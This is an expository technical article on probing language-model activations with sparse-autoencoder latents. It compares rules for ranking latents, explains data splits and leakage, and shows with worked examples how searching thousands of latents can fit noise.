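# Choosing sparse-autoencoder latents for probing with labeled examples

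## What a sparse-autoencoder probe is and where labels enter

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal state to detect a property of the input. For a language model, the property might be the language of a text, its sentiment, or whether a user wants help with something harmful. The usual probe works directly on the numbers the model computes. To build a sparse-autoencoder probe, researchers first convert those numbers into a much longer list of units, only a few of which are active at once, and then use labeled examples to choose which units to keep. They hoped that the units would correspond to concepts people recognize, and that a classifier built from a handful of them would need fewer examples, or perform better on unfamiliar data, than one built on the original numbers. Results have been mixed, and they are hard to interpret because more than one part of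 the procedure could produce a good score.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector of numbers per token, called an activation. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides sparse autoencoders for the open model Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers and activations with 4,096 coordinates.

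Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the practice of fitting a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer. They worked with image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers: a probe has trainable parameters of its own, but its training never changes the network under study. For a yes-or-no property the standard choice is logistic regression, which turns an activation x into a probability:

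p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here w holds one weight per coordinate and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to maximize the probability of the correct labels. This problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. Researchers usually add a penalty on the size of the weights, called regularization. An L2 penalty (the sum of squared weights) shrinks all of them, while an L1 penalty (the sum of absolute values) pushes many to exactly zero. A logistic regression on all coordinates of the raw activation is called a dense probe, and it is the baseline that more elaborate probes should outperform.

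### The sparse autoencoder

A single coordinate of a network's internal state seldom represents just one thing. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by storing them along overlapping directions. This works because few features are present in any one input. If that explanation is right, it may be possible to separate the features by rewriting each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large set.

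A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that attempts this. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give its general form, an encoder followed by a decoder:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is a latent. To compute it, the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with that latent's own direction, adds a constant, and passes the result through σ, which sets most entries to zero. The decoder then adds up one learned direction per active latent, scaled by the latent's value, to produce x̂, an approximation of the original activation. The whole set of latents with their directions is the dictionary. Training typically minimizes

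‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

where the first term measures reconstruction error, S(z) penalizes activity among the latents, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two.

Versions of the SAE differ mainly in σ and S. Early versions use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and an L1 penalty on z. This penalty increases with the size of the latent values, so it makes active latents systematically too small. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' JumpReLU sets a latent to zero when it falls below a threshold learned for that latent, and penalizes the number of active latents directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the K largest values and needs no penalty.

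An SAE's width is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The Qwen3-8B SAEs have a width of about 65,000, sixteen times the size of the activation, and an L0 of 50 or 100, so roughly one latent in a thousand is active. The Gemma-2-9b SAE used in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) is far less sparse, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 408.

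The training objective has no terms for concepts such as French, sentiment or harm, and Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion unlabeled activations. Some latents are still easy to name. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes one that is active almost only on apostrophes. It is inactive on some apostrophes, and two other latents cover those in contractions such as "we'll" and "don't". A person labeling text would probably have used a single apostrophe category. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, so whether the dictionary has recovered a particular concept has to be checked separately. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) accordingly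 treats the dictionary's directions as candidate estimates of the model's features.

### Building a probe for French text

Researchers used labels to select a few units from a model before they applied this method to SAEs. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used it on the neurons of language models. They defined a k-sparse probe as a linear classifier with at most k nonzero coefficients, and lowered k to see how few neurons were enough. One task was to recognize the language of passages from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. For French, they found single neurons that almost worked as detectors.

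The SAE version of the procedure replaces neurons with latents. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran it on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. To apply their method to the question "is this text French?", we could start with 1,000 training passages, half of them French.

1. Train an SAE on activations from general text, or download one. This uses no labels. The general text may well contain French, but nobody has marked where.
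2. Run the language model on each passage and record the activation at one layer. Kantamneni and colleagues take the last token, since by then the model has processed the whole passage. Others pool, which means combining the values from all tokens, for instance by taking the mean or the maximum. No labels.
3. Pass each activation through the encoder. With the Qwen3-8B dictionary, a passage becomes a list of some 65,000 numbers, nearly all zero. No labels.
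4. Rank the latents by how far their average value on French passages lies from their average on the others. This uses labels.
5. Keep the top k and discard the rest. Kantamneni and colleagues use 16 latents when they want a probe that is easy to read and 128 when they want performance; Tyagi and Heimersheim keep 1,024. The cut follows the ranking, so it depends on the labels too.
6. Fit a logistic regression on the k remaining values. This uses labels again.
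7. Score the result on passages that played no part in the earlier steps. Here labels serve only to mark the answers right or wrong.

With k = 1, the probe is a cutoff on one latent. If the top-ranked latent averages 6 on French passages and 0.2 on the rest, a cutoff between those values may be enough to identify the French passages.

An SAE probe therefore uses labels twice, first to choose its latents and then to set their weights. Descriptions of the method can obscure this. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents sparse probing as a test of whether single latents isolate concepts "without explicit supervision". The dictionary was learned without labels, but the test finds those latents by comparing labeled positives with labeled negatives. A latent that separates French from other text is weaker evidence about the dictionary if it was found by searching 65,000 candidates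 than if someone had picked it in advance.

The labels also reflect any peculiarities of the dataset. If every negative passage is English, a latent for accented letters or for "anything other than English" could rank as high as a latent for French. Gurnee and colleagues similarly note that a dataset contrasting politicians' names with random tokens cannot distinguish a unit for politicians from a unit for people in general. Even their French neurons, which look about as specific as such units get, respond to French names in text in other languages.

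### Scores and data splits

Most of the studies compare probes by AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cutoff moves. AUC equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe for French scores two French passages 0.9 and 0.4 and two English passages 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four French-English pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

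Accuracy, the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly, depends on the cutoff. In the same example, a cutoff of 0.5 gets two of the four passages right and a cutoff of 0.3 gets three. Accuracy also depends on how common the positives are. On a test set with 5% French text, a classifier that always outputs "no" is 95% accurate, while its AUC is 0.5. AUC avoids both problems, but it averages over cutoffs that no one would choose in practice. Tyagi and Heimersheim, who are concerned with monitoring for rare misbehavior, therefore also report how many positives a probe catches when false alarms are limited to 1% of negatives.

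These scores are meaningful only on data that did not shape the probe. Usually, the training set is used to rank latents and fit weights, the validation set to choose settings such as k or the strength of regularization, and the test set to compute the final score. The ranking has to use only the training set, which is easy to overlook because ranking looks more like data preparation than learning. Ranking the latents on all available passages before splitting the data lets the test passages influence which latents are chosen.

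When labeled examples are scarce, a separate validation set takes up data needed for training. Kantamneni and colleagues set aside 20% of the non-test data for validation when they have more than 128 examples. With 13 to 128 they use six-fold cross-validation, and with 4 to 12 they hold out two examples at a time. With three or fewer they choose settings on the training examples themselves. Tyagi and Heimersheim, who train on as few as one positive example, fix all settings beforehand and use no validation in their main results. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that they picked their SAEs and values of k by test AUC on the ordinary datasets, which they call a slight leakage. The effect on any one result is probably small, since they relied on trends across more than a hundred datasets.

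### Where a gain could come from

Once training has fixed the SAE, its latents are a function of the activation and of nothing else. They cannot contain anything about the input that the activation lacks. Information theory states this as the data processing inequality: if z depends on the property Y only through x, then

I(Y; z) ≤ I(Y; x)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Some information may even go missing on the way. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained linear probes for harmful requests on SAE reconstructions, and on unfamiliar prompts these did worse than probes on the original activations.

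A linear probe can still classify better from the latents than from the raw coordinates, even though the latents hold no more information. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the bytes in its file. The printout holds at least as much information, but only the picture lets a person recognize the lion in time to run. A linear probe can use only what a weighted sum can extract, and because σ is nonlinear, a weighted sum of latents can draw boundaries that a weighted sum of raw coordinates cannot. A nonlinear transformation can help even if it is untrained. On a handwritten-digit task, Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained, randomly initialized network cut a probe's test error from 8% to 2%.

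When an SAE probe beats a dense probe, the gain must come from one or more of three sources: structure the dictionary learned from unlabeled text, the restriction to a few units chosen with labels, or differences in how the researchers treated the two probes.

People hoped the dictionary would help because it was trained on billions of unlabeled activations, while the probe has only a thousand labeled passages. If that training has already produced a separate direction for French, the labels are needed only to identify it. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this to help most when labels are scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong.

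Restricting a probe to a few latents could help even with a mediocre dictionary. A dense probe on Qwen3-8B fits 4,096 weights and a constant. With 1,000 passages, it has more weights than examples and can usually separate the training set perfectly whatever the labels are, so it relies on regularization to avoid overfitting. A probe on 16 latents fits only 16 weights and a constant. Smith and colleagues reasoned that a probe with so few parameters would be less likely to pick up minor accidental patterns, though they later became less sure of the argument. Choosing the 16 latents from 65,000 is also flexible enough to fit noise. The restriction does not require an SAE, since Gurnee and colleagues applied it to ordinary neurons.

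SAE and dense probes can also perform differently because they were treated unequally, which is easy to miss. Kantamneni and colleagues use an L1 penalty for SAE probes and L2 for dense ones. This is defensible, but it means the two classifiers differ in more than their inputs. A method tuned over ten settings also has an advantage over one tried with a single setting. Pooling can matter more than either. The argument from information assumes that both probes use the same tokens, but an SAE probe that takes each latent's maximum over a whole passage uses activations from tokens that a dense probe on the last token doesn't receive. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the dense probe a learned weighting over all tokens, much of the apparent advantage of pooled SAE probes disappeared. Lamsiyah and colleagues hold that a fair comparison must give both probes matched information.

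Matching the baseline removes differences in treatment, but it doesn't separate the effect of the dictionary from the effect of selection, because the labels always select from that dictionary's latents. One way to separate them is to keep the ranking method and replace the dictionary with one that has learned much less. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes such a test. Core parts of the SAE stay at their random initial values, and the single top-ranked latent still reaches an accuracy comparable to that of a fully trained SAE.

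## Scoring latents on labeled examples

To rank latents, researchers need a rule that turns each latent's values on the labeled examples into a single score. They use several rules, and the top-ranked latent can depend on which one they choose.

### Scoring each latent separately

Suppose we have three positive passages and three negative ones. Latent A takes the values 4, 5 and 3 on the positives and 0 on every negative. Latent B takes the value 30 on the first positive and 0 on everything else. A is the better detector because any cutoff between 0 and 3 separates the two classes, while B misses two of the three positives.

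Mean-difference ranking still puts B first. If m⁺ is a latent's average over the positives and m⁻ its average over the negatives, the score is

s = |m⁺ − m⁻|

which comes to 4 for A and 10 for B. The rule is popular because it is cheap: one pass over the data gives the score of every latent. The absolute value also lets in latents that respond to the negatives, and these can be just as useful. In one task, Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether a historical figure was male. The best single latent they found responds to references to women, and a probe on it alone reaches an AUC of 0.892.

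The rule's weakness is that it depends on the size of the values. One extreme passage was enough to put B on top. A latent that is active on almost everything can also rank high if its values are large and slightly larger on the positives. For example, in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), the latent with the largest mean difference for recognizing "clean" events was dense and unselective. The main candidate was a different latent, which met a minimum AUC and passed controls for nuisance variables.

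An obvious remedy is to divide by the spread of the latent's values. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) does this by converting each latent to z-scores (subtracting its overall mean and dividing by its standard deviation) before taking the mean difference. A then scores 1.92 and B only 0.89, because B's one large value also inflates its standard deviation. The F-statistic is a close relative. It divides the variation between the classes by the variation within them:

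F = [ |P|(m⁺ − m)² + |N|(m⁻ − m)² ] / [ W / (n − 2) ]

Here |P| and |N| are the numbers of positives and negatives, m is the average over all n examples, and W is the sum of squared distances between each value and its own class's average. This gives 24 / 0.5 = 48 for A and 150 / 150 = 1 for B. On a given dataset, the F-statistic and the standardized difference always rank latents in the same order, since both increase with the strength of the correlation between latent and label. Both take as little compute as the mean difference, but they tend to make the opposite error, overrating latents that are consistent but barely active. A latent that takes the value 0.01 on every positive and 0 on every negative has no variation within classes, so its F-statistic is infinite. With only a few examples, this can happen by chance.

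Single-latent AUC ignores the size of the values and uses only their order. A tie counts as half a pair in the right order:

AUC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (|P| × |N|)

All nine pairs are in the right order for A, so its AUC is 1. For B, three pairs are in the right order and six are tied at zero. Each tie counts as half, so its AUC is 6/9, or 0.67. Most of the computation is sorting each latent's values. Ties matter a lot for SAEs because most latents are zero on most inputs. If a latent is inactive on all negatives and active on a share r of the positives, its AUC is ½ + r/2. Such a latent scores only 0.6 if it is active on a fifth of the positives, so it ranks below a mediocre latent with an AUC of 0.7. This ranking is reasonable for a probe with one latent but can be a mistake for a larger probe, because several narrow and precise latents may work well together.

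Mutual information, introduced above as a limit on what latents can contain, can also serve as a score:

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) log₂ [ p(z, y) / (p(z) p(y)) ]

If we record only whether a latent is active, A provides 1 bit about the label, the maximum for two equally common classes, and B provides 0.19 bits. Mutual information can also detect relationships that the other rules miss, such as a latent with moderate values on positives and either very low or very high values on negatives. But a logistic regression on that latent could not make much use of the pattern, because its output either only rises or only falls as the latent increases. Mutual information is also harder to compute. Gurnee and colleagues estimated it from distances between neighboring values, but their method was designed for continuous data and is a poor fit for SAE latents, which have many exact zeros.

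| Rule | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 4 | 10 |
| Mean difference of z-scores | 1.92 | 0.89 |
| F-statistic | 48 | 1 |
| Mutual information (active or inactive) | 1.00 bit | 0.19 bits |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Some forms of normalization don't solve B's problem. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, ranks SAE latents of the image generator SDXL by their share of the total activity. The score is a latent's average on images of the concept divided by the sum of all latents' averages there, minus the same ratio for images of other concepts. This helps if one class produces more activity than the other. But within a class it divides every latent's average by the same number, so a latent with one huge value keeps its advantage. If A and B were the only latents, B would score 10/14 and A 4/14.

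### Duplicates, gaps and joint selection

Another problem with scoring latents separately is that the scores don't account for what the other selected latents already provide. Suppose the example also includes a latent C, a near-copy of A with values 4, 4 and 3 on the positives and 0 on the negatives, so its AUC is also 1. With k = 2, AUC ranking selects A and C, although C adds almost nothing once A is in the probe.

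So far this does no harm, because A is sufficient by itself. Now we add a fourth positive passage on which A, B and C are all inactive, and a latent D that is 2 on that passage and 0 everywhere else. The AUCs of A and C both drop to 0.875, and D's is 0.625. The top two are still A and C, so the probe misses the fourth passage, even though A and D together would have separated the classes perfectly.

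Gaps of this kind are common in SAEs. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that indicate the first letter of a word in the open model Gemma-2-2B. In one SAE, a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" was active on most such words but not on "short". Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead and supplied the information about the first letter. The researchers call this absorption.

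Their explanation is that the sparsity penalty rewards it. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Whenever f₂ is present, f₁ is too. Consider an SAE with two latents, whose encoder directions are f₁ − δf₂ and f₂ and whose decoder directions are f₁ and f₂ + δf₁, where δ is between 0 and 1. On an ordinary S word, the first latent has the value 1 and the second 0. On "short", the values are 1 − δ and 1, and the decoder returns

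(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

which is exactly right for any δ. Total activity on "short" is 2 − δ, so an L1 penalty is smallest when δ = 1, and at that point the general latent is inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty, since using fewer latents per token leaves more of the fixed budget for reconstructing everything else. For ranking, the result is that some positives are covered only by latents like D. These latents respond to so few of the positives that a separate score will usually place them far down the list.

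Joint methods can avoid both problems. The most common method fits a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on all candidate latents and ranks them by absolute weight. In the example, moving any positive weight from C to A leaves the penalty unchanged and improves the fit slightly, so C ends up with a weight of exactly zero. D gets a nonzero weight as long as the penalty is not too strong, because no other latent covers the fourth passage. If C were an exact copy of A, the penalty would be the same however the weight was divided between them, and which one ranked higher would be arbitrary. An L2 penalty would split the weight evenly and keep both.

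The size of its L1 weight is not a very reliable way to rank a latent, though. The L1 penalty favors latents with large values because they need only small weights, but those small weights then put them low in the ranking. Putting latents on a common scale first removes this effect. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* adds that the weights are biased and change with the number of latents in the regression. It therefore fits several regressions on its shortlist and ranks each latent by its median position across them. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) instead gives each latent an artificial counterpart, fits one logistic regression on real and artificial latents together, and ranks the real ones by a statistic that compares the two. In a sentiment task, the top latent was active on 74% of inputs, and another of the highest-ranked latents was active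 on only 5.2%.

Gurnee and colleagues proposed two further methods. One, adaptive thresholding, starts with a probe on many units, keeps the units with the largest weights, fits a new probe on them, and repeats until few are left. The remaining units get new weights each time others are removed, and a single run produces probes for a range of k, the number of units used.

Optimal sparse probing looks for the best possible set of k units:

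minimize Σ loss(yᵢ, w·zᵢ) + c‖w‖², with at most k nonzero entries in w

Trying every set of k latents is impractical for an SAE. A dictionary with 65,536 latents has more than 2 billion pairs, and the number of sets grows rapidly with k. Gurnee and colleagues used a cutting-plane algorithm, which builds an increasingly tight lower bound on the loss and stops once some set attains it, but they first had to reduce the candidates to 50. The resulting set is guaranteed to have the lowest loss only among those candidates, on the training examples, and at one value of c, so it may not be the best set on new data.

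The last rule does not require running the SAE on the labeled examples at all. It trains an ordinary dense probe with weights w and compares w with the direction e that the encoder uses for each latent:

cos(w, e) = w·e / (‖w‖ ‖e‖)

Once the probe exists, scoring all the latents in a dictionary takes one matrix multiplication. The rule uses labels only through the dense probe, so it inherits any irrelevant pattern the probe has picked up. It also leaves out the latent's constant and threshold, so it can favor a latent that points in nearly the right direction but is inactive on most of the positive examples.

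### How the rules compare

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of these rules, using neurons. They tested seven open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on more than 100 yes-or-no tasks. The tasks fell into ten groups, including natural and programming languages, parts of speech, compound words such as "social security", and facts about people such as their occupation. For each combination of model, task and layer, they selected between one and eight neurons with each rule and fitted a new logistic regression on them.

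The measure of performance is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are positive, and recall is the share of positives that the probe flags. The table gives F1 on held-out data at the best layer, averaged over models and tasks.

| Rule | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 | Runtime (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
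| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The differences are small. With one neuron, L1 weights do worst, probably because they come from a regression on many neurons, and the neuron with the largest weight in a joint fit need not be the one that works best alone. L1 beats the mean difference from three neurons on and leads by 1.6 points at eight, as one would expect if scoring neurons separately selects redundant ones. Optimal sparse probing falls behind L1 at k = 6 and above, where it often reached its 60-second time limit. Gurnee and colleagues were impressed that the mean difference came so close despite its simplicity, but they also note that even randomly chosen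 neurons contain substantial information about the tasks.

The setup may have made the rules look more alike than they are. To save computing time, Gurnee and colleagues first kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences in each layer, and only 50 for optimal sparse probing. Even the 1,024 cutoff removed half of the 2,048 neurons per layer in the smallest Pythia model and fifteen out of every sixteen in the largest. It could therefore exclude a reliable neuron with small values before the other rules were applied. Neurons are also seldom exactly zero, unlike SAE latents, so we can learn little from the comparison about how well the rules work on a latent like B.

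They recommended the mean difference when speed matters, adaptive thresholding to cover a wide range of k, and optimal sparse probing when a guarantee justifies the longer runtime. They also suggested using a fast method to find promising neurons and a slower one to refine the choice. SAE researchers do something similar. To find the best single latent for each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues took the 128 latents with the largest mean differences and fitted a one-latent probe on each.

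The first-letter study made a more limited comparison, between two rules for choosing SAE latents. Chanin and colleagues trained a dense probe for each of the 26 letters and picked the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity to the probe. They then repeated the selection with L1 weights, picking the latent with the largest positive weight. Average F1 was nearly identical across the layers and SAEs they compared, so they kept the cosine rule, which is simpler and takes less compute. For most letters, one or two latents stood out, and they suspect that any reasonable method would have found them. The agreement is therefore mainly evidence about concepts that have an obvious latent of their own. Under either rule, no SAE had latents that matched the dense probes.

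All these rules measure the association between a latent's values and the labels, which is what a classifier needs. This association is weaker evidence about what changing the latent would do. In an example from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026), Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Setting the top-ranked latent to zero hardly changes this probability, while setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero raises it to 0.403.

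They also prove that the problem is general. Labeled examples only show how the model's output varies along the directions in which their activations differ. An intervention can push the activation in another direction, and two models that agree on every example could respond to that push in opposite ways. No score computed from the examples alone, such as a mean difference, correlation or probe weight, can distinguish the two models. In tests that set single latents to zero, predictions from the model's gradients got the direction of the effect right in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions from linear probes.

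People also use these rankings for steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change the model's behavior. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ranks latents by absolute mean difference, keeps the highest-ranked ones and computes a steering vector from them. On Llama-3.1-8B, these vectors often worked better than vectors computed from the unfiltered activations. For sycophancy, for example, the success rate of a difference-in-means vector rose from 16% to between 20% and 26%, depending on the number of latents kept. With 50 test prompts per concept, one prompt changes the success rate by two percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little.

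### How many latents to keep

The best number of latents depends on the purpose of the probe and on how the SAE represents the concept. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with two latents for words starting with L, one for the capital letter and one for lowercase. Adding the second latent to the probe raised F1 by about 0.08, and each latent after that added less than 0.01. For N, which was not split this way, F1 hardly changed. They treat an increase in F1 of more than 0.03 as a sign that the SAE has divided a concept between latents.

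Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on k latents, with k from 1 to 512, and found that test AUC increased with k on almost all of their 113 datasets. Most of the curves rose gradually, though some jumped at a particular k. Gurnee and colleagues found an extreme case when they looked for a neuron that detects false statements. Probes on few neurons did poorly, and performance kept improving until about k = 1,024, where accuracy reached 90% in the best layer. They concluded that the probe was probably detecting a diffuse reaction to unexpected text.

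The gains from keeping more latents level off. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) used an SAE for GPT-4o with about 512,000 latents and selected latents by mean difference. Keeping 1,000 was roughly optimal regardless of training set size, but performance was not very sensitive to the number. For detecting harassment, ten latents were competitive when there was plenty of training data. Zhao and colleagues tried keeping 1,000 to 10,000 latents for steering Llama-3.1-8B and also found no single best number.

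Baker chooses k automatically. The method trains a probe to tell the parts of an image that show an object from the parts that don't, first on all latents and then on the top k. It keeps the smallest k, up to 64, whose accuracy on held-out images is at least 95% of the full probe's. A binary search finds this k with about six probes. The search assumes that accuracy never falls as k grows, so Baker records every k it tries. Because the procedure generates no new images, it needs about 2,000 to 9,000 times less computation than some alternatives, which test their choices by running the image model repeatedly.

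The result of comparing two dictionaries also depends on k. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares a trained SAE for Gemma 3-4B with a dictionary taken directly from the model's unembedding matrix, which turns final activations into next-token scores. The SAE does better at small k, because a single good latent may identify a whole class of documents, but by k = 50 the two perform equally well. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports results on the same 113 datasets only for k = 1 and k = 5, so its scores depend heavily on the best few latents. A probe built for maximum accuracy would use many more latents.

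### Width and L0

Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary width made almost no difference to probing performance, even though a wider dictionary offers more latents to choose from. They tried all the available SAEs for one layer of Gemma-2-9B, with widths from about 16,000 to 1 million, and averaged over datasets, k and L0. Narrower SAEs did slightly better. One possible reason is that the extra latents in wider SAEs tend to be more specific. That helps if the task is equally specific, but it spreads a broad concept over more latents, and Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs.

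L0 had a much clearer effect, with probes improving as more latents were active per token. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) finds the same on this benchmark with a newer type of SAE. It compares 40, 80, 160 and 320 active latents, and 320 was best in every setting. On a different benchmark, SAEBench, 320 was among the best levels but not always first. Some other results are harder to interpret because the experiments changed two things at once. For instance, *Beyond SAEs* tests dictionaries 4, 8 and 16 times the size of the activation, with L0 values of about 32, 64 and 128, so any difference could come from either width or L0.

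Part of the explanation is that the precision and recall of individual latents vary with L0. In the first-letter study, latents from SAEs with a low L0 had high precision and low recall. When they were active, the word usually began with the right letter, but they were inactive on many other words that did. Latents from SAEs with a high L0 had low precision and high recall. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reproduces this trade-off on artificial activations whose true features are known. A probe with many latents can compensate for low precision by combining several of them, but it cannot detect a positive example on which all its latents are zero.

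In the first-letter study, average F1 for single latents was highest at an L0 of roughly 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, since the best L0 differed from letter to letter and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an SAE trained with the wrong L0 learns incorrect features. If so, L0 determines which concepts have a usable latent, and no ranking rule can make up for a poorly chosen L0.

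In these findings, the probes that score best use many latents, from dictionaries in which many latents are active at once. Both properties make them more like a dense probe, which weakens the hope of building a probe from a few readable latents.

### Binarizing and refitting

Some researchers binarize the latents before fitting the probe, replacing each value with 1 if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. In the example with three positives, a threshold of 1 turns A into 1, 1, 1 and B into 1, 0, 0 on the positives. If we binarize before ranking, even the mean difference puts A first, with a score of 1 against 0.33 for B. But binarizing also removes the difference between weak and strong responses.

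Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that binarized SAE probes did better than ordinary probes on safety-related datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues took each latent's maximum over the text, binarized it at the same threshold of 1, and found that the resulting probes did worse than probes on the original values. They point out that the earlier study also combined information from all tokens and used the entire dictionary, while its baseline used only one token. Binarization was therefore only one of several possible reasons for the earlier result.

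The ranking rule only decides which k latents enter the final logistic regression, so their order within the top k does not matter. Two rules that order the latents differently will produce the same probe if they select the same set, which may be why the choice of rule seems to matter so little in practice. The regression can also correct some ranking mistakes. If latent B is selected because of its one large value, the regression can still give it a small weight, but it cannot use a latent that the ranking left out.

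The type of penalty in this last regression seems not to matter much. Kantamneni and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which may leave the finished probe relying on fewer than k latents. Tillman and Mossing also used L1 but saw no difference when they varied the penalty.

They also tried a more drastic change, skipping the function σ that sets most latents to zero. When they took the maximum over all tokens, selecting and fitting on the values before σ worked about as well as using the normal latents. On sentiment, where they used only the last token, it was competitive with an ordinary dense probe. In the sentiment case, the probe without σ is itself a dense probe whose weights must be a combination of the selected encoder directions, because each latent is a linear function of the activation, and so is any weighted sum of latents.

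## How searching thousands of latents can fit noise

Gurnee and colleagues are among those who argue that a probe with few weights is less likely to overfit. This holds if someone picks the probe's units in advance. If they use the labels to pick the units, that choice is part of the fit, and with a large dictionary it can account for more of the fit than training the weights does.

### Counting the possible choices

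The number of bits it takes to write down a choice is one measure of its flexibility. Picking one latent out of 16,384 takes 14 bits, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384. Picking 16 takes

log₂ [16,384! / (16! × 16,368!)] ≈ 180 bits

By comparison, n yes-or-no labels contain at most n bits. With 20 labeled examples, naming the 16 latents takes nine times as many bits as listing the labels. More data doesn't always help, because researchers also tend to keep more latents when they have more data. In their standard setting, Kantamneni and colleagues train on up to 1,024 examples and keep as many as 128 latents. Choosing 128 latents out of 16,384 takes about 1,075 bits, which is still enough to encode every label.

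These are upper limits. Mean-difference ranking is a fixed rule, so with 20 labels it can select at most 2²⁰ of the 2¹⁸⁰ possible sets. Counting bits is still a good way to judge whether a close fit could be luck.

Suppose one of 16,384 latents perfectly separates 10 positives from 10 negatives. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 examples into two classes of 10, so specifying the labels takes 17.5 bits. Naming the latent, and whether it is higher on the positives or the negatives, takes 15 bits, only 2.5 fewer. If none of the latents were related to the labels, we would therefore expect 2^(−2.5), or 0.18, of them to separate the classes perfectly. If the latents are also independent of each other, at least one will do so in about one dataset out of six, so a perfect latent is weak evidence of a real relationship. With 50 examples per class, specifying the labels takes 96 bits and the number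 of perfect latents expected by chance falls to around 2^(−81), so finding one is overwhelming evidence.

### The best of 16,384 useless latents

Perfect separation is an extreme case. To see how good a useless latent usually looks after a search, suppose that all latents are independent of the labels and of each other, and that their values follow a normal distribution with variance 1. With n examples per class, each class average has a variance of 1/n. The gap between the two averages therefore has a mean of zero and a standard error of

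√(2/n)

Any one latent has about a 1 in 16,000 probability of showing a gap of more than four standard errors in either direction by chance. A search through 16,384 latents will find roughly one such gap, and the largest gap is typically about 4.1 standard errors from zero. The AUC of the latent with the largest gap is approximately Φ(g/√2) on the training examples, where g is the gap measured in standard deviations rather than standard errors and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

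| Examples per class | Largest gap (standard deviations) | Training AUC | AUC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 512 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

With 10 examples per class, the best useless latent looks like a good detector. With 512 it looks barely better than guessing, and with 2,000 that small advantage almost disappears. The last row is close to the setup in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which trains on 4,000 examples for each of 35 tasks, though its classes are not always the same size.

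The number of examples matters much more than the size of the dictionary. Increasing the dictionary from 16,384 latents to a million raises the largest gap only from 4.1 to about 5.0 standard errors.

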